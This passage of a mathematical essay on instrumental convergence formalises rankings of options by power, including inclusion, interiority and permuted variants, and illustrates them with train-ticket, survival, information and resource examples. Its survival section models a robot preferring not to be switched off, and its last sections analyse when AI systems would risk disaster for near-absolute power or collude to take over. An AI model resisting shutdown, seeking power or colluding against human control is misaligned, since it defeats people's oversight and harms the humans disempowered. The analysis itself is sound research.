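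These degenerate cases show that a ranking's strength doesn't indicate how many choices it covers. A weakly convergent ranking may cover vastly more pairs than an absolutely convergent one, which may cover only one. Deleting pairs from a strictly or absolutely convergent ranking never makes it less convergent, so a ranking can have no exceptions simply because it omits the difficult cases.

We can also add pairs by combining rankings. The definitions test each pair separately, so combining two strictly convergent rankings gives another, and the same is true for the other senses. Each sense therefore has a largest ranking, which contains every pair that passes its test. The largest absolutely convergent ranking lies inside the largest strictly convergent one, which lies inside the largest weakly convergent one, so a stronger prediction never covers more choices than a weaker one.

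A convergence claim is therefore informative only if it specifies both the sense of convergence (weak, strict or absolute) and the ranking of options. Tarsney, for example, examines several ways of ranking options by the power they give an agent, and accepts that the two simplest will rarely if ever apply to a real agent's options, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

### What agents would risk for the higher option

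Predictions about free choices say little about what an agent would give up to get the higher option. Tarsney considers an agent that can either accept the lower subtree tⱼ or gamble. With probability p the gamble ends in an outcome o⁻ that the agent dislikes, and otherwise it leads to the higher subtree tᵢ. The agent gambles if

(1 − p)·u(tᵢ) + p·u(o⁻) > u(tⱼ)

which means that it accepts any risk below

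p* = (u(tᵢ) − u(tⱼ)) / (u(tᵢ) − u(o⁻))

If the agent strictly prefers tᵢ, this limit is above zero. Under absolute convergence, almost every agent therefore accepts some small enough risk. Under strict convergence, some agents do, because H is greater than L and so cannot be zero, but the rest may refuse any risk. Under weak convergence, every agent may refuse any risk.

To compare agents, let o⁻ be each agent's own worst outcome. A fixed outcome would not work as a penalty because, by permutation symmetry, every outcome is some agents' favourite. The table shows how many agents choose the higher option at different levels of risk, assuming independent uniform utilities. In the last column, three train lines replace the pass. Each line reaches its own destination with probability 0.34 and each of the other two destinations with probability 0.33.

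| Risk of the worst outcome | Choice of o₁ or o₂, over o₁ alone (strict) | Pass, over surprise ticket (absolute) | Three 0.34 lines, over surprise ticket (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 100% | 49.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 50% | 0% |

The larger menu loses its majority as soon as it carries any risk. A quarter of all agents had chosen it only because they were indifferent between the menus and their coin landed that way, so even a tiny risk makes them refuse it. They would also refuse it over any other drawback they mind, and having more options often has drawbacks. Gallow points out that a larger menu takes more deliberation, and that having more options than others can provoke resentment and competition.

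The agents who remain may accept very large risks. One in three agents likes o₁ least and would accept any risk short of certainty to avoid being stuck with it. With other strictly ranked pairs, some agents would also take risks to get the lower-ranked option. For example, the traveller with utilities of 1 for the coast, 0.5 for the mountains and 0 for home would accept up to a 25% risk of ending up at home to take the direct train instead of going to the junction.

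For any absolutely ranked pair, there is some risk above zero that every agent with preferences would accept. We can rescale each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 without changing its choices. The limit p* is then positive and continuous over a closed and bounded set of utility functions, so it has a smallest value above zero. That value is one third for the pass but only about 0.5% for the three lines. Although everyone prefers the lines to the surprise ticket, no agent would accept a risk above 2% to get them. At a 10% risk, almost half of all agents would still choose the strictly ranked menu, but none would choose the absolutely ranked lines.

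The strength of a convergence claim therefore depends on how many agents prefer an option, not on how much they would sacrifice for it. Thorstad thinks an argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would accept disempowering humanity to gain power. Tarsney thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an advanced agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. That would require well-motivated assumptions about the distribution of its goals and about the losses and risks it would face.

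## Which kinds of power are convergent, and how strongly

Staying in operation, holding resources and knowing more all seem to serve many goals because they give an agent more power. Tarsney uses "power" to mean the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney considers four ways to make "wider range" precise, and the resulting rankings differ in how strongly they converge.

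With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner gives one outcome for certain, and points nearer to a corner make that outcome more probable. The agent has finitely many pure strategies and can randomize among them, so the lotteries in a subtree form a point, a line segment or a convex polygon. The same reasoning applies to more outcomes, in more dimensions.

Let A be the set of lotteries in the higher subtree and B the set in the lower one. The four rankings require the following:

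- **Inclusion**: A contains all of B and at least one other lottery.
- **Interiority**: all of B lies in the interior of A, away from its edges.
- **Permuted inclusion**: for some permutation of the outcomes, A contains all of the permuted version of B and at least one other lottery.
- **Permuted interiority**: for some permutation of the outcomes, all of the permuted version of B lies in the interior of A.

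Inclusion and permuted inclusion also have reflexive versions, which drop the requirement of an extra lottery.

### Inclusion is strictly convergent

If A contains all of B, no agent does worse with A, because the best lottery in B is still available. In the earlier notation, L is zero, so the higher option has a share of at least one half. This is enough for weak convergence. Strict convergence also requires a positive probability that an agent does better with A.

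The two stations from the discussion of regularity show why there always is. Both stations have the same three lines, and the larger one also has a fourth, which reaches the coast or the mountains with probability 0.5 each. Any trip on the three shared lines ends at home with probability at least 0.2, and a trip on the fourth never does. A straight cut across the triangle where home has probability 0.1 therefore separates the fourth line's lottery from all the others. For a traveller who values the coast and the mountains at 1 and home at 0, any lottery is worth one minus its probability of home, so the fourth line is worth 1 and the other lines at most 0.8.

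The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees such a cut whenever a point lies outside a closed set without dents. The direction of the cut determines a utility function that favours the point over everything in the set. If the gap in utility is δ, changing each utility by less than δ/2 cannot reverse the preference. Here the gap is 0.2, so every traveller whose utilities lie within 0.1 of (1, 1, 0) also prefers the fourth line. Regularity gives those travellers positive probability, so H is above zero. Since L is zero, this proves strict convergence.

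Inclusion is not absolutely convergent, because many agents have no use for the extra lotteries. A traveller who cares only about getting home takes the home line at either station, and so tosses a coin between the stations. If utilities are independent and uniform, two travellers in nine would use the fourth line and the rest toss a coin, so 61% of travellers choose the larger station.

### Interiority is absolutely convergent

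A lottery is in the interior of A if we can move a small distance from it in any direction, keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, and still be in A. A lottery that gives some outcome probability zero cannot be in the interior of any set, since a small move in one direction would make that probability negative. Interiority can therefore rank a pair only if every lottery in B gives every outcome a positive probability.

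The proof that interiority is absolutely convergent is short. Take an agent that does not value all outcomes equally, and let l be its best lottery in B. There are two outcomes, b and w, such that the agent values b more than w. Since l is in the interior of A, we can move a small probability ε from w to b without leaving A. The new lottery is better for the agent by

ε·(u(b) − u(w)) > 0

so A contains something better than anything in B. This holds for every agent except the indifferent ones, whose probability is zero. The earlier examples of absolute convergence, where a surprise ticket loses to a pass and to three lines with a reliability of 0.34, both have this form. The surprise ticket's lottery is the centre of the triangle, and the alternatives surround it.

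Interiority is also the largest absolutely convergent ranking. Suppose a ranking places A above B, but some lottery in B is not in the interior of A. We can then draw a straight line through that lottery with all of A on one side or on the line itself. An agent whose utilities increase in the direction away from A finds nothing in A better than this lottery. That agent has preferences but does not strictly prefer A to B, which absolute convergence rules out. One option must therefore extend beyond another in every direction before we can predict, without knowing agents' preferences, that practically all of them will choose it.

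### Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent

Inclusion and interiority can't compare a ticket to the coast with a flexible ticket to either the mountains or home, because the flexible ticket doesn't offer the coast. Yet the flexible ticket seems to give its holder more power. Tarsney argues that if we want to predict behaviour without knowing an agent's goals, the measure of its power should not depend on which outcomes it can bring about. This motivates the permuted rankings. Swapping coast and mountains turns the coast ticket into a mountain ticket, and the flexible ticket includes that option, so permuted inclusion ranks the flexible ticket higher. If agents never rank two destinations equally, two thirds of random agents choose the flexible ticket.

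Weak convergence follows from pairing each agent's utility function with the one that results from swapping the utilities of coast and mountains. One agent in the pair prefers B to its swapped version exactly when the other has the opposite preference. Permutation symmetry makes the two agents equally likely, so B and its swapped version are equally likely to be the better set. Adding further lotteries to the swapped version cannot make it less attractive, so the higher option's share is at least one half.

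It need not be any more than that. Tarsney compares a single lottery with a choice of two:

| Option | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower option | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Higher option, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Higher option, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping o₁ and o₂ turns the lower option into the first lottery of the higher option, so permuted inclusion ranks the higher option above the lower. But o₃ has the same probability in every lottery, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers o₁ or o₂. Agents that prefer o₁ take the lower option, while agents that prefer o₂ take the higher option and then choose its second lottery. They value the second lottery more than the first, but would have taken the higher option even if it offered only the first. By permutation symmetry, the two preferences are equally likely, and agents that value o₁ and o₂ equally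 choose either option with equal probability. The odds are therefore exactly even under every admissible distribution, so permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent.

### A correction for cyclic permutations

The pairing argument works for a swap because swapping twice restores the original utilities. Tarsney states the result for every permutation, but it is false in that form. Suppose a red train reaches the coast, the mountains and home with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a blue train does so with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Shifting the red train's probabilities one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, gives the blue train's. The reflexive version of permuted inclusion therefore ranks each train at least as high as the other, so weak convergence would require even odds between them.

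But some travellers may value one destination at 1 and the others at 0. Those who want the coast take the red train, and those who want the mountains take the blue train. Those who want to go home also take the blue train, because 0.3 is better than 0.1. Two thirds of these travellers therefore take the blue train. If they make up 90% of all travellers and the other 10% have independent uniform utilities, the distribution is admissible and the blue train's share is 65%. If the 90% are easy to please instead, its share is 35%. So no weakly convergent ranking can compare the two trains.

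The result does hold if we allow only permutations that leave each outcome in place or swap it with one other. From here on, permuted inclusion and permuted interiority use only these permutations. With this restriction, the ranking is not transitive. A third train with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 is one swap away from both the red train and the blue train, so it ranks equal to both, but the red and blue trains cannot be ranked against each other. This is not a fatal problem, because the definitions of convergence do not require transitivity, but it makes "equal power" an odd relation.

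Permutation symmetry guarantees that the two trains have the same average value across all agents. POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues use in reinforcement learning, is an average of this general kind. Equal averages don't imply that equal shares of agents prefer each train, because a few agents may gain a lot from one while many gain a little from the other.

### Permuted interiority is strictly convergent

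Tarsney's proof for permuted interiority builds on the two previous results and also needs the restriction to permutations that undo themselves. To see why, suppose the red train's passengers could also move one percentage point of probability from any destination to any other. A permuted version of the blue train's lottery would then be in the interior of the red train's set, but two thirds of hard-to-please travellers would still take the blue train.

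With the restriction, the proof runs as follows. Let B′ be the permuted version of B, which lies in the interior of A.

1. B and B′ are equally likely to be the better set, by the pairing argument.
2. Every agent with preferences strictly prefers A to B′, by the proof for interiority. Every agent that finds B′ at least as good as B therefore prefers A to B.
3. Some agents prefer B to B′ and still prefer A to B. If B and B′ are the same set, everyone prefers A and there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise, take a utility function that favours B and change it gradually into one that favours B′, without passing through any that value all outcomes equally. Somewhere on the way, B and B′ are equally good, and A is better than both. A small step back makes B slightly better than B′ but still worse than A.
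4. Agents close to that point fill a region with non-zero volume, so they have positive probability. They tip the balance in favour of A.

The path in step 3 exists because there are at least three outcomes.

Tarsney uses an example with four outcomes to show that permuted interiority is not absolutely convergent, but the example works for permuted inclusion instead. One action lets the agent choose between o₁ and o₂, and the other gives o₃ or o₄ with probability one half each. An agent that prefers both o₃ and o₄ to the other two outcomes takes the second action. Permuted interiority does not rank the two actions, because the choice between o₁ and o₂ produces a line segment, which has no interior in the three-dimensional space of lotteries over four outcomes.

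A different case establishes the claim. Suppose one option offers every lottery that gives o₁ a probability of at least 0.5 and o₂ and o₃ at least 0.05 each. The other option is the single lottery (0.15, 0.15, 0.7). Swapping the probabilities of o₁ and o₃ gives (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which is well inside the first option's set. An agent that values only o₃ still chooses the single lottery, because it gives o₃ a probability of 0.7, while the first option gives at most 0.45.

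The table shows the higher option's share in an example of each ranking, with the red and blue trains for comparison.

| Pair | Independent uniform | 90% hard to please | 90% easy to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: four train lines over three | 61% | 51% | 66% |
| Interiority: three 0.34 lines over the surprise ticket | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion: two lotteries over (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
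| Permuted interiority: the large set over (0.15, 0.15, 0.7) | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Unranked: red train over blue train | 50% | 35% | 65% |

None of the four rankings covers every choice, or even every choice with a predictable majority. For example, the junction from the first railway example beats the direct train under every admissible distribution, but no permutation of the direct train's lottery is available at the junction, because no outcome there has a probability of 0.8. Tarsney notes that some strictly convergent rankings are somewhat broader than permuted interiority.

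### Survival

An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so its destruction leaves only one lottery. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Survival therefore offers every lottery that destruction does, and inclusion ranks it higher if the agent could also do something that leads to a different lottery.

A chess robot, for example, could enter a tournament with three possible outcomes: the robot wins, another program wins, or the organisers call it off. These have probabilities 0, 0.9 and 0.1 if the robot is switched off or stays on without entering, and 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 if it enters. If robots' utilities for the three outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed, half of all robots would want to enter and so prefer to stay on. The rest are indifferent between staying on and being switched off. If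 they choose by tossing a coin, 75% of all robots choose to stay on.

Tarsney adds that survival will typically rank higher by interiority too, except when the lottery after death lies exactly on the boundary of what the agent could do if it survived. This exception includes every case where the agent's destruction makes some outcome impossible, as it does here with the robot's victory. A robot that wants only not to win can't do better than being switched off, whatever it could do if it stayed on. Survival is absolutely convergent only if every outcome remains possible after the agent's death. This might be true if the outcomes were a win for White, a win for Black and a draw, and another program would play in the robot's place. The surviving robot would also need to be able to shift the probabilities in every direction.

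The idealisation can fail. A machine that is running but idle still uses electricity, and its presence may change how people act. If the outcomes record whether the agent is alive, doing nothing can never reproduce the lottery that follows its death. Gallow gives the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is to kill itself.

The result also concerns a choice between surviving and dying, which is much simpler than most choices that involve danger. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. If desires are normally distributed, an agent that picks a complete plan at the start is much more likely to begin with roulette, because many more plans begin that way. Gallow concludes that a bias towards having more choices later is not a bias towards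 self-preservation. None of the four rankings compares the two options if each way the game can end is a separate outcome. The safe option makes one outcome certain, and no plan that starts with roulette makes any outcome certain.

### Information

An agent that gathers information before acting can still do whatever it would have done otherwise, by ignoring what it learns. In Tarsney's trees, gathering information means going to a chance node where each branch leads to the same set of actions, with probabilities that reflect what the agent has learned. Taking the same action on every branch gives the lottery that action had at the start, so the set of available lotteries either grows or stays the same.

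Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with a $1 bet on a horse called Red Rum and a free tip from a tipster. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half of the time, and Red Rum wins with probability 0.8 after such a forecast and 0.3 otherwise. Without the tip, the bettor can use only the first two of these strategies or a mixture of them:

| Strategy | Win $1 | No bet | Lose $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
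| Always bet | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Never bet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet only after a forecast of a win | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bet only after a forecast of a loss | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

An agent that maximizes money expects to gain 10 cents by betting without the tip and 30 cents by following it. If agents' utilities over the three outcomes are independent and uniform, the tip would change the decision of only one agent in six. The others would always bet or never bet, whatever the tip, so they are indifferent to hearing it. Listening therefore has a share of 58%. Inclusion ranks listening higher, but interiority does not, because "always bet" and "never bet" remain at the edge of the larger set.

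This is closely related to Good's theorem, which holds that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. The informed agent picks the best act for each possible finding, while the uninformed agent must pick one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow compare the informed agent to a government that can set taxes separately in each state. Such a government can't do worse than it would with a single national system, since it could still set the same taxes everywhere. The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

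"Free" here means that the observation takes no money, time or lost opportunities, which is a large idealisation. The theorem also requires that making the observation does not affect the events on which the agent's success depends. In Gallow's example "Pay for Ignorance", an agent that wants only paperclips will soon decide whether to hand over one paperclip. A reliable predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over, and none otherwise. Before deciding, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If it hears the prediction, it will see no reason to hand over the paperclip, so it expects to have received nothing. If it stays ignorant and chooses the act that would be the best news about the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip and can expect to end up with 100 − 91 = 9. It therefore gives up the 90 paperclips.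 The inclusion argument does not apply, because the probability of the reward depends on the agent's own strategy.

Ahmed and Salow also argue that the theorem can fail when observation is inexact. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, which the observer can read only to within one position. A bet on odd or a bet on even costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before the observer looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so the observer should refuse both. If the hand is at 53, looking leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The observer makes the losing bet at every other position too, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents. The example depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow claim only to show that the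 theorem is not a platitude, not to settle that dispute. Tarsney's trees leave out such cases, because an agent at a choice node knows which node it has reached.

### All-purpose resources

Money, energy and computing power can make an agent more effective at many different tasks. If they make it more effective at everything it might want to do, interiority ranks having them above not having them. Suppose a traveller can choose among three train lines, each of which reaches its own destination with probability 0.5 and each of the other two with probability 0.25. Extra money would raise the first probability to 0.6 and lower the others to 0.2 on every line, so the new set of lotteries would surround the old one. The traveller would gain 0.15 times the difference between their utility for their favourite destination and their average utility for all three, so anyone who isn't indifferent between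 the destinations would take the money if it were free.

Tarsney regards this case as more tenuous than survival or information, because assuming that a resource helps with every end is a considerable idealisation. Even a small exception weakens the result. If the money improves the coast and mountain lines but not the home line, having it still ranks higher by inclusion but not by interiority. Most travellers who like home best would then be indifferent to the money. With independent uniform utilities, the money's share falls from 100% to 86%.

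How the agent gets the resource also matters. The bank robbery in Thorstad's example might provide the same sum as an inheritance, but it rules out every outcome in which the bank keeps its money. The lotteries available after the robbery therefore do not include all the lotteries available to someone who leaves the bank alone, and the robbery does not rank higher by either inclusion or interiority.

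### Are these results true by definition?

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then more of it is always useful. Birthday candles are also useful in that sense if they require no sacrifice, as is the ability to dance the Macarena, but it doesn't follow that superintelligent systems will have candles or dance by default. Gallow adds that an observer who doesn't know an agent's ends can't tell what would count as this kind of power for it.

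Tarsney replies that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but are tautologies only in the sense that all mathematical truths may be. Unlike the definition Gallow criticises, the rankings do not refer to the agent's ends, so an observer can check whether one set of lotteries contains another without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks the results matter because they have implications for how much agents would sacrifice or risk to get the higher option, and because they partly vindicate more specific claims about survival, information and resources. Idealised results can be informative even if their conditions never hold exactly, as with Good's theorem or theorems about infinitely repeated games.

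This reply is more convincing for interiority than for inclusion. If an agent can have a candle without giving up any lottery, and the candle makes even one new lottery available, then inclusion ranks having the candle higher, and the proof of strict convergence applies to the candle just as it does to survival. Inclusion therefore doesn't distinguish what people usually call power from anything else that adds to an agent's options without removing any. Interiority does much better, because a candle doesn't help an agent make every outcome more probable. The permuted rankings also avoid part of the objection, since they can rank an option higher even if it closes off some outcomes.

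Gallow also sees no reason to assume that one agent's power, defined relative to its ends, comes at the expense of anyone else's. Tarsney agrees that power as the four rankings measure it does not inherently come at others' expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, without taking power from the others. Tarsney thinks one agent's power does come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, but leaves open exactly when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others.

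## Why no convergent ranking covers every choice

Inclusion, interiority and their permuted versions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair and still be convergent. A ranking is complete if, for any two subtrees, it places at least one at least as high as the other. Tarsney's Proposition 5 states that no complete ranking can be weakly convergent and also have a strict part that is strictly convergent. The proof establishes the stronger result that no complete ranking is even weakly convergent.

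The earlier choice between a surprise ticket and a coast ticket is a problem for complete rankings, since either ticket can be the more popular one. But each ticket offers a single lottery, so its holder has no influence over where the journey ends, and one could object that the choice has nothing to do with power. The proof avoids this objection by using two options that each give the agent influence over all outcomes equally.

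### Avoiding the worst or aiming for the best

Suppose a traveller can buy one of two new tickets, and the possible destinations are the coast, the mountains and home. With the veto ticket, the traveller rules out one destination and goes to each of the other two with probability 1/2. With the boost ticket, the traveller names one destination and goes there with probability 3/5, or to each of the other two with probability 1/5.

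The veto ticket is worth 1 to a perfectly easy-to-please traveller, who can rule out the one bad destination. The boost ticket is worth 4/5 to the same traveller, because the bad destination still has a probability of 1/5. For a perfectly hard-to-please traveller, who wants only one destination, the boost ticket is worth 3/5 and the veto ticket is worth 1/2.

Adding a few travellers with independent uniform utilities makes either type of population admissible and barely changes the result. So almost everyone buys the veto ticket under one admissible distribution, and almost everyone buys the boost ticket under another. A ranking that places either ticket above the other is wrong under one of these distributions. Ranking them as equal also fails, because weak convergence would then require even odds under every distribution. A complete ranking must do one or the other, so it can't be weakly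 convergent.

The proof works for any number of outcomes n ≥ 3. The veto gives n − 1 outcomes an equal chance, and the boost gives one outcome a probability of 3/(n + 2) and each of the others 1/(n + 2).

| Type of agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly easy to please | 1 | (n + 1)/(n + 2) |
| Perfectly hard to please | 1/(n − 1) | 3/(n + 2) |

With only two outcomes, ruling one out guarantees the other, so every agent with a preference would choose the veto. A complete convergent ranking exists in this case because every admissible distribution gives the same odds.

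### What decides between the two tickets

With three outcomes, the choice depends only on r, the position of the middle outcome between the worst at 0 and the best at 1. The tickets are worth:

veto: (1 + r)/2

boost: (3 + r)/5

The veto ticket is worth more exactly when r is above 1/3. Since the three conditions barely constrain the distribution of r, the veto ticket's share can be anything strictly between 0% and 100%.

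Tarsney leaves calculations with particular distributions to future research. If utilities are independent and uniform, r is uniform too, so a random traveller buys the veto ticket with probability 2/3. If we replace slightly more than a quarter of the travellers with perfectly hard-to-please ones, most travellers no longer buy it.

Whether the veto or the boost is better also depends on the number of outcomes. The veto is better only if the utilities between the worst and the best have a high enough average. The threshold is 1/3 with three outcomes, 1/2 with four and about 0.66 with a hundred. If these utilities are independent and uniform, the veto and the boost are equally likely to be better with four outcomes. With a hundred, the boost is almost certainly better, because the average of the 98 utilities is nearly always close to 0.5, which is below the threshold.

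More outcomes also allow for more kinds of agent. Tarsney describes agents whose utilities are tightly clustered apart from a few outliers, and who would most want power over those extreme outcomes. Others might value about half of all outcomes near 1 and the rest near 0. They would mainly want to be sure of getting an outcome from the good half, and would care little about the very best or worst.

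The veto ticket offers every lottery in which no destination has a probability above 1/2. The boost ticket offers every lottery in which each destination has a probability of at least 1/5. In the triangle of lotteries, these sets are two smaller triangles that point in opposite directions, and neither contains the other. Swapping destinations leaves both sets unchanged, so the permuted rankings don't order them either.

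### Complete measures of power

Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived from first principles, without reference to how the agents come to have their utility functions, will be either incomplete or non-predictive. Complete measures are easy to construct, but their rankings do not reliably match what random agents choose.

Tarsney's example of such a measure finds the highest probability the agent could give each event, meaning each set of outcomes, and averages these probabilities. The veto ticket scores about 0.69 and the boost ticket 0.65. *Empowerment* (2013) describes a measure from information theory, the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. This is roughly the amount of information the agent could send to its future self by acting. If the traveller's sensors register only the destination, the veto ticket has a capacity of 0.58 bits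 and the boost ticket 0.21. Both measures rank the veto ticket higher, which is the wrong ranking for a population of mostly hard-to-please travellers.

Other measures score how well someone could achieve each of many possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes axioms for combining a person's chances of attaining every possible goal into one number. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), the resulting measure raises each chance to some exponent before combining them. If the possible goals are to reach the coast, the mountains or home, the boost ticket ranks higher, because it offers a 3/5 chance of each and the veto ticket only 1/2. If the goals are instead to avoid the coast, the mountains or home, the veto ticket ranks higher, because it makes each goal certain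 and the boost ticket offers only a 4/5 chance. The first list contains the goals of perfectly hard-to-please travellers and the second those of perfectly easy-to-please ones. The choice of list therefore supplies information about goals that the measure seemed not to need. The second paper shows that the measure can be read as assuming that every goal on the list is equally likely.

POWER requires a distribution over reward functions, and even when that distribution is known, the option with the higher average value may not be the more popular one. Suppose 60% of travellers are perfectly hard to please and 40% are perfectly easy to please. The veto ticket has an average value of 0.70 and the boost ticket 0.68, yet 60% of travellers buy the boost ticket. The veto ticket has the higher average because the 40% who prefer it each gain 0.2 from it, while the other 60% would each lose only 0.1.

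*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives a more familiar example. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more POWER because it keeps all three careers open. But students who prefer one of the college careers have no reason to go to trade school first. If each career is equally likely to be a student's favourite, two thirds of students go straight to college.

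Economists who study freedom of choice have met the same problem. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, considers a ranking in which one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. If any preference is possible, this ranking reduces to set inclusion and leaves most menus unranked. Counting the options on each menu gives a complete ranking, but Foster considers it profoundly arbitrary. Kenneth Arrow's alternative, which ranks menus by the expected utility of their best option, is also complete, but someone has to assign probabilities to the different preferences.

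Partial information about preferences can still be very useful. Foster imagines a film fan who on some nights wants as many dance scenes and as few fights as possible, and on other nights the reverse. A menu with the most dance-heavy film and the most fight-heavy one is better on any night than a menu of two films in between, even though neither menu contains all the films in the other. Similarly, an observer who knew only that r is above 1/3 for every traveller could predict that all of them would buy the veto ticket.

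Another response is to measure power relative to a single utility function, as *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does to study how a person can lose power by following an AI's advice. The paper calls a prior over rewards the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking, and avoids using one since the person has only one utility function. This approach suits a study of what one person loses, but it doesn't help an observer predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals.

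### How small a strict majority can be

The same two tickets provide an example of how slim the majority for a strictly higher-ranked option can be. Suppose a combined ticket lets travellers decide after buying it whether to use the veto or the boost. It offers everything the veto ticket does and more, so inclusion ranks it higher, and a random traveller is more likely to choose it. Only travellers with r below 1/3 gain from the addition, however. The rest are indifferent, apart from ties between outcomes or tickets, and toss a coin:

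share of the combined ticket over the veto ticket = 1/2 + P(r < 1/3)/2

| Distribution | Veto over boost | Combined over veto | Combined over boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform utilities | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% hard to please, 10% uniform | 7% | 97% | 53% |
| 90% easy to please, 10% uniform | 97% | 52% | 98% |

If 99.9% of travellers are easy to please, the share who choose the combined ticket over the veto ticket falls to about 50.02%. An observer would have to watch tens of millions of travellers to distinguish this from an even split. If the combined ticket also had a slight drawback that every traveller minded, its share would drop below 0.1%.

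### Absolute and near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that these gaps matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Its set of lotteries is the whole triangle, which contains every other set, so inclusion ranks absolute power above any lesser situation. Interiority also ranks it higher if the agent could not otherwise make any outcome impossible. For example, everyone with preferences would choose absolute power over the boost ticket, which is never worth more than 4/5. But the veto ticket can rule out an outcome, and perfectly easy-to-please agents are as happy with it as with absolute power because they only want to avoid one destination.

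Absolute power can also be worth a large risk. Suppose an agent can keep its ticket or gamble on absolute power, and again gets its worst outcome if it fails. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, it should gamble whenever its chance of success is greater than the value of the ticket. If it holds the boost ticket, a hard-to-please agent needs a chance above 60% and an easy-to-please one needs a chance above 80%. If utilities are independent and uniform, no agents give up the boost ticket for a 50% chance of absolute power, three quarters give it up for a 75% chance, and all give it up for a 95% chance. For the veto ticket, the shares who gamble at those same odds are 0%, 50% and 90%.

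Absolute power is very unlikely in practice. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because both the value of a subtree and the probability that a random agent chooses it vary continuously with the lotteries it offers. The value does vary continuously, and an agent that can bring about any outcome with probability 0.99 gets at least 0.99 on the same scale. But the probability of choosing the subtree can jump when some agents are indifferent between it and an alternative, because even a slight reduction in its value can make all of them choose the alternative.

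The next table shows how many agents prefer each degree of power to the veto ticket. Each row gives the probability that an agent could bring about the outcome it chooses, with the remainder split evenly between the other two. The first row is the boost ticket.

| Reliability | Independent uniform utilities | 90% hard to please, 10% uniform | 90% easy to please, 10% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 93% | 3% |
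| 90% | 89% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 10% |
| 100% (absolute power) | 100% | 100% | 55% |

In the last column, the share rises from 10% to 55% only when power becomes absolute. At 99% reliability, easy-to-please agents would still face a 0.5% chance of the one outcome they dislike, which they could avoid entirely with the veto ticket. Therefore, no convergent ranking can place even 99% reliability above the veto ticket. These agents would lose very little by taking near-absolute power, but they have no reason to take it. Tarsney allows for such cases, saying that this kind of power will tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their other prospects are already very good or seeking power has major drawbacks.

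### One dominant agent or many competitors

The philosopher Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power. He compares an AI's best plan for taking power with its best alternative. Which one the AI prefers depends on how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be and how satisfied it would be without the power. If an AI could take over the world very easily and by many routes, the risk of failure would hardly matter, and it could probably find a route that avoided whatever it objected to doing. Only a very weak form of instrumental convergence would then be needed, since the AI would just have to value the results of a takeover more than its best alternative. When takeover is harder, whether the AI would seek power depends on its particular options and motives.

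Tarsney contrasts an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power with agents that face many competitors, as people do today. Even the most powerful people now can't hope for near-absolute power, and seeking power usually brings great risks and rules out attractive options such as a quiet private life. In that situation, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

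The number of agents is not decisive by itself, though. Carlsmith thinks it is far from obvious that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone, because other capable systems would already exist and could help constrain it. But several AIs might be able to take power easily by working together, either because they shared long-term goals or because each expected to benefit from a deal. If they had the same goals, each would value joint control over every outcome as much as absolute power of its own. If their goals differed, each would get only what the deal allowed, and whether an agent chose to join could again depend on how easy it was to please.

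## When desires are independent and symmetric about a mean

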